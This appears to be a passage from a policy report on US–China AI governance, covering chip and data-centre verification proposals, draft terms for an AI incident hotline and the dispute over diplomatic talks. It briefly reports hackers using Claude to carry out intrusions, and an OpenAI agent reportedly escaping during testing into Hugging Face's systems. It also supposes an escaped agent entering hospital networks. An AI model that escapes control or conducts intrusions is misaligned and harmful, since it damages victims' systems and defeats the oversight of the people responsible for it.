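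Investigators can sometimes trace an intrusion to an AI agent. In November 2025 Anthropic said that hackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. It judged with high confidence that the Chinese state was behind them. Anthropic could describe the operation in detail because the hackers used its service, which gave it records of their activity. If they had run an open model on their own computers, no company would have had those records, and the victims would have had to reconstruct the attack from the traces left behind.

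### Proposals for checking a limit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) says inspectors must check both that declared computing does what its owner says it does and that nobody is running large amounts of undeclared computing. It describes six largely independent ways of doing this, from security features inside chips to whistleblowers and spies.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty terms under which inspectors would continuously monitor chips at declared sites, and owners would have to switch off any chips whose use nobody could verify. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates joint monitoring of data centre gates as feasible in under two years. American and Russian inspectors did something similar at missile factories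 under the START nuclear treaty.

Governments and companies would not want foreign inspectors to read their data. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a method that would avoid this. Devices on a data centre's cables would compute a hash, a short code that serves as a fingerprint, for each piece of data entering or leaving. Inspectors would receive only the hashes and later pick some at random. The data centre's owner would then have to supply the original data to a secure facility, which would rerun the work and check that it matched. If one record in a thousand were false, 3,200 random checks would have about a 96 per cent chance of catching at least one.

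Each side could watch the device's signals through optical splitters, so neither would have to trust a processor the other had built. But the method works only if guards make sure no data leaves by another route, and it cannot find a hidden data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) says a government that cheats would probably use small secret data centres.

Other proposals would track the chips themselves. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, discuss chips that reply to signals from servers at known locations. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives within five milliseconds comes from a chip less than about 500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the owner could have delayed it. Avellar and Grunewald add that cheats could take over the servers,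 or use unusually fast connections to make a chip seem to be somewhere else. They estimate that the chip software would cost under $1 million and the servers at most $12.5 million a year. In March 2026, a US House of Representatives committee unanimously approved a bill requiring location checks on exported chips.

Inspections can also fail. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men connected with the server maker Super Micro. According to the indictment, non-working replicas with copied serial numbers took the place of servers that had already gone to China, and one of the men posed as a law firm's assistant during the inspection.

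Avellar and Grunewald designed these checks for American export enforcement but suggest they could later help monitor an international agreement. China would need to be persuaded to accept them, because an American chip that reported its location to American servers would raise fears of tampering. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that an American rule sending chips through the United States for testing had already raised such fears in China.

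The technology is also far from ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that those most needed for a treaty are the least developed. One is a meter inside the chip that counts its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that the meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough chips to have it. On that estimate, if work began at the end of 2026, the meters would be widespread between 2032 and the end of 2034. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get around most of the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, but they depend on people being willing and able to speak, which would be hard for an engineer in a secret Chinese or American programme.

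Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how China and the United States would check each other's enforcement at home, and what would happen after someone detected a violation. The second question matters more, given that the cyber pledge set no penalty for a breach.

A modest first step would be to exchange lists of large data centres and updates on what each country's models can do, as *The Closing Window* (2026) recommends. Each government could check much of the other's list against its own satellite pictures. The exchange would not limit what either country builds, but it would give officials practice in checking the other side's claims.

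### Draft terms for the incident channel

The incident channel needs no new chips, and officials could settle its terms in a few meetings. The draft below adapts two proposals from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American research group. *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, by Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh, recommends a voluntary line run by civilian agencies and used routinely as well as in emergencies. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, by Godek and Elmgren, proposes adding regular meetings modelled on the maritime safety talks. The time limits in the draft are illustrative.

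| Term | Draft | Past failure it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A government should send an alert if an AI system run from its territory malfunctions, escapes control or falls into criminal hands, and the result endangers people in the other country or could look like a state attack | Breaches of the 2015 cyber pledge depended on intent, which was hard to prove |
| Who answers | A civilian duty officer, on call day and night, who may confirm receipt and pass on technical facts without asking superiors | In 1999 and 2001 Chinese officials waited for their leaders to settle a position |
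| Time limit | The other side must confirm receipt within 30 minutes and send a first technical reply within six hours | The 2015 crisis annex allowed 24 hours for an answer, which could be a refusal |
| Content | Times, affected systems, network addresses and ways to stop the problem, with no accusations | The 2024 Geneva talks became an exchange of complaints |
| Drills | A test message every week, two unannounced calls a year and one joint exercise; both governments publish the response times | Outsiders cannot tell whether the older hotlines work |
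| Disputes | The line stays open whatever else happens, and a government that wants to leave gives 90 days' written notice | In August 2022 Beijing cancelled military contacts overnight |
| Review | Technical staff meet within 30 days of an alert, and once a year on a fixed date | The special meeting on the 2001 collision took more than five months; the AI talks had no second date |

Under the draft, a government "should" send an alert but "must" answer one. A government that keeps quiet about an accident may never get caught, so a strict duty to report would be as hard to check as the nuclear statement. A duty to answer is easier to check because the caller knows at once when nobody responds. Publishing response times would let everyone else know too, which would make silence more embarrassing than it was in 2022 or 2023.

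The two countries already have similar thresholds for the most serious alerts. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event likely to kill at least dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage. This definition is consistent with the top tier of a Chinese disaster plan and with SB 53, a California law on AI. The threshold would be too high as the only trigger for an alert, because a false alarm can provoke retaliation before anyone dies.

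The hardest part may be choosing who answers calls from the other government. Elmgren and Koh suggest the State Department with CAISI for the United States, and the foreign ministry with the internet regulator for China. The Asia Society counts at least nine American bodies that help govern advanced AI and finds that none is clearly responsible for the relevant decisions. Each government would have to settle this internally before it could give the other a contact.

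An alert also has to be believable. DefenseScoop (2024) describes an unofficial exercise with US and Chinese participants in which a faulty algorithm caused a weapon to kill another country's pilot. The participants quickly concluded that neither military would believe the death was an accident.

The content rule is a partial answer. Xiao mentions a real incident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into the systems of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Suppose another escaped agent got into Chinese hospital networks. An American message that only called this an accident would prove nothing. If the message also listed the addresses the agent was using and explained how to shut it out, Chinese engineers could try the instructions within minutes. An attacker would be unlikely to give its victim the means to end the attack.

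A government can't report something it doesn't know about, however an agreement is worded. Elmgren and Koh acknowledge that both countries have poor systems for collecting reports from companies. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Even 24 hours is too long for a runaway agent, so companies would need a direct line to the duty officer.

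### The dispute over talking

Advocates of regular talks argue that officials who know each other can clear up a misunderstanding in hours. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, call for "a habit of talking". Talks take little effort and a mistaken retaliation could do great harm, so preventing even one would justify them. General Milley's calls to his Chinese counterpart in 2020 and 2021 are good evidence for this view, but the 2001 collision is evidence against it, because the maritime agreement did not help American diplomats reach anyone quickly. Regular talks may help only when leaders already want to calm things down.

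Critics reply that China uses talks to buy time. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) attributes this view to experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, who want any dialogue to be combined with maximum pressure. Their best evidence comes from 2015, when Washington held back sanctions to protect Xi's visit and then never imposed them. Commercial theft was rising again within about two years.

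A similar delay would matter more in AI. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that leading Chinese models were only "a matter of months behind". If Washington postponed a chip rule for a year to keep talks going, the United States could lose much of its lead. Limits that nobody can verify are riskier still. If both governments promised six months of testing before each release and only one complied, that country's companies would fall six months behind.

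This is a strong argument against unverified limits, but a weaker one against an alert line or an exchange of testing methods, which would require the US to give up very little. It also depends on the assumption that talks make Washington hold back, but in November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened chip controls three days before the presidents met. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants tighter controls, thinks they are compatible with cooperation on safety.

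Chinese scholars see the same controls as the main reason for distrust. From their perspective, Washington is asking China to help make AI safe while trying to keep China from catching up in it. The Fudan commentary on the May summit calls chips the most "readily verifiable test" of both sides' sincerity. It objects to Washington's conditions for selling them, which are that it takes a share of the revenue and tests the chips first. Cai Cuihong, also at Fudan, accepts exchanging incident reports and testing methods, but says China would not be "folded passively" into rules that the United States wrote alone. Cai also wants developing countries to have a say, which is close to Beijing's official preference for the United Nations.

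Beijing has got part of what it wants. Jerdén, Tiezzi and colleagues (2026), in *CEIAS Considers*, note that the September summit gave Xi the symbols of equal status but no easing of export controls. Singer rejects trading chips for safety promises, as do MacCarthy and Schonander. Xiao suggests a much smaller step, that governments avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. Xiao also admits that Beijing has not published a clear agenda.

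Companies and scientists may be able to keep working together when governments stop. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) reports that unofficial talks between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua, which began in 2019, helped prepare the Geneva meeting and continued after official talks stopped. In *Ahead of Beijing* (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren, 2026), three Americans describe a trip to China that spring to discuss the loss of human control over AI. Engineers also contained the escaped OpenAI agent partly with an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and using it required no diplomacy.

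Xiao describes an "expertise-authority gap" in which companies and universities know most about the risks while governments have the power to act in a crisis. Scientists can therefore prepare an agreement but can't commit a government to it. They are also exposed to politics, and Xiao reports that Chinese and American researchers have fewer chances to meet and that some worry about future travel. Companies also have rivalries. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown in September while warning that Chinese companies might pull ahead.

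### Evidence that would settle it

The case for regular talks may soon be tested. Trump has been holding back an arms package for Taiwan worth about $14 billion, and if it goes ahead, Beijing will probably suspend some contacts. If Chinese duty officers keep answering test messages on the AI line that week, advocates of regular talks will have their best evidence yet. If they stop answering on the AI line as well as the military ones, having civilians run it will have made no difference.

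To show that talks buy time for China, critics would need to identify export rules that Washington delayed or weakened for the sake of AI meetings. A narrowing gap between the two countries' models would not be enough, because the gap was already small before the presidents agreed to new talks. In March 2026, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7 per cent on Arena, a widely used ranking.

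The claim that easing chip controls would bring cooperation has been tested only weakly. After Trump cleared sales of the H200 chip, China agreed to an AI dialogue but took no step on safety that required giving something up, and its companies ordered few of the chips. A clearer test would be for Washington to lift a restriction that matters to Beijing and see whether a Chinese laboratory then lets foreign evaluators examine an unreleased model.

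Much of the evidence on companies and scientists may already exist. Interviews with laboratories in both countries could show whether anyone passed a safety warning across the border while official AI talks were stopped, how long it took to arrive, and whether the recipients fixed the problem.
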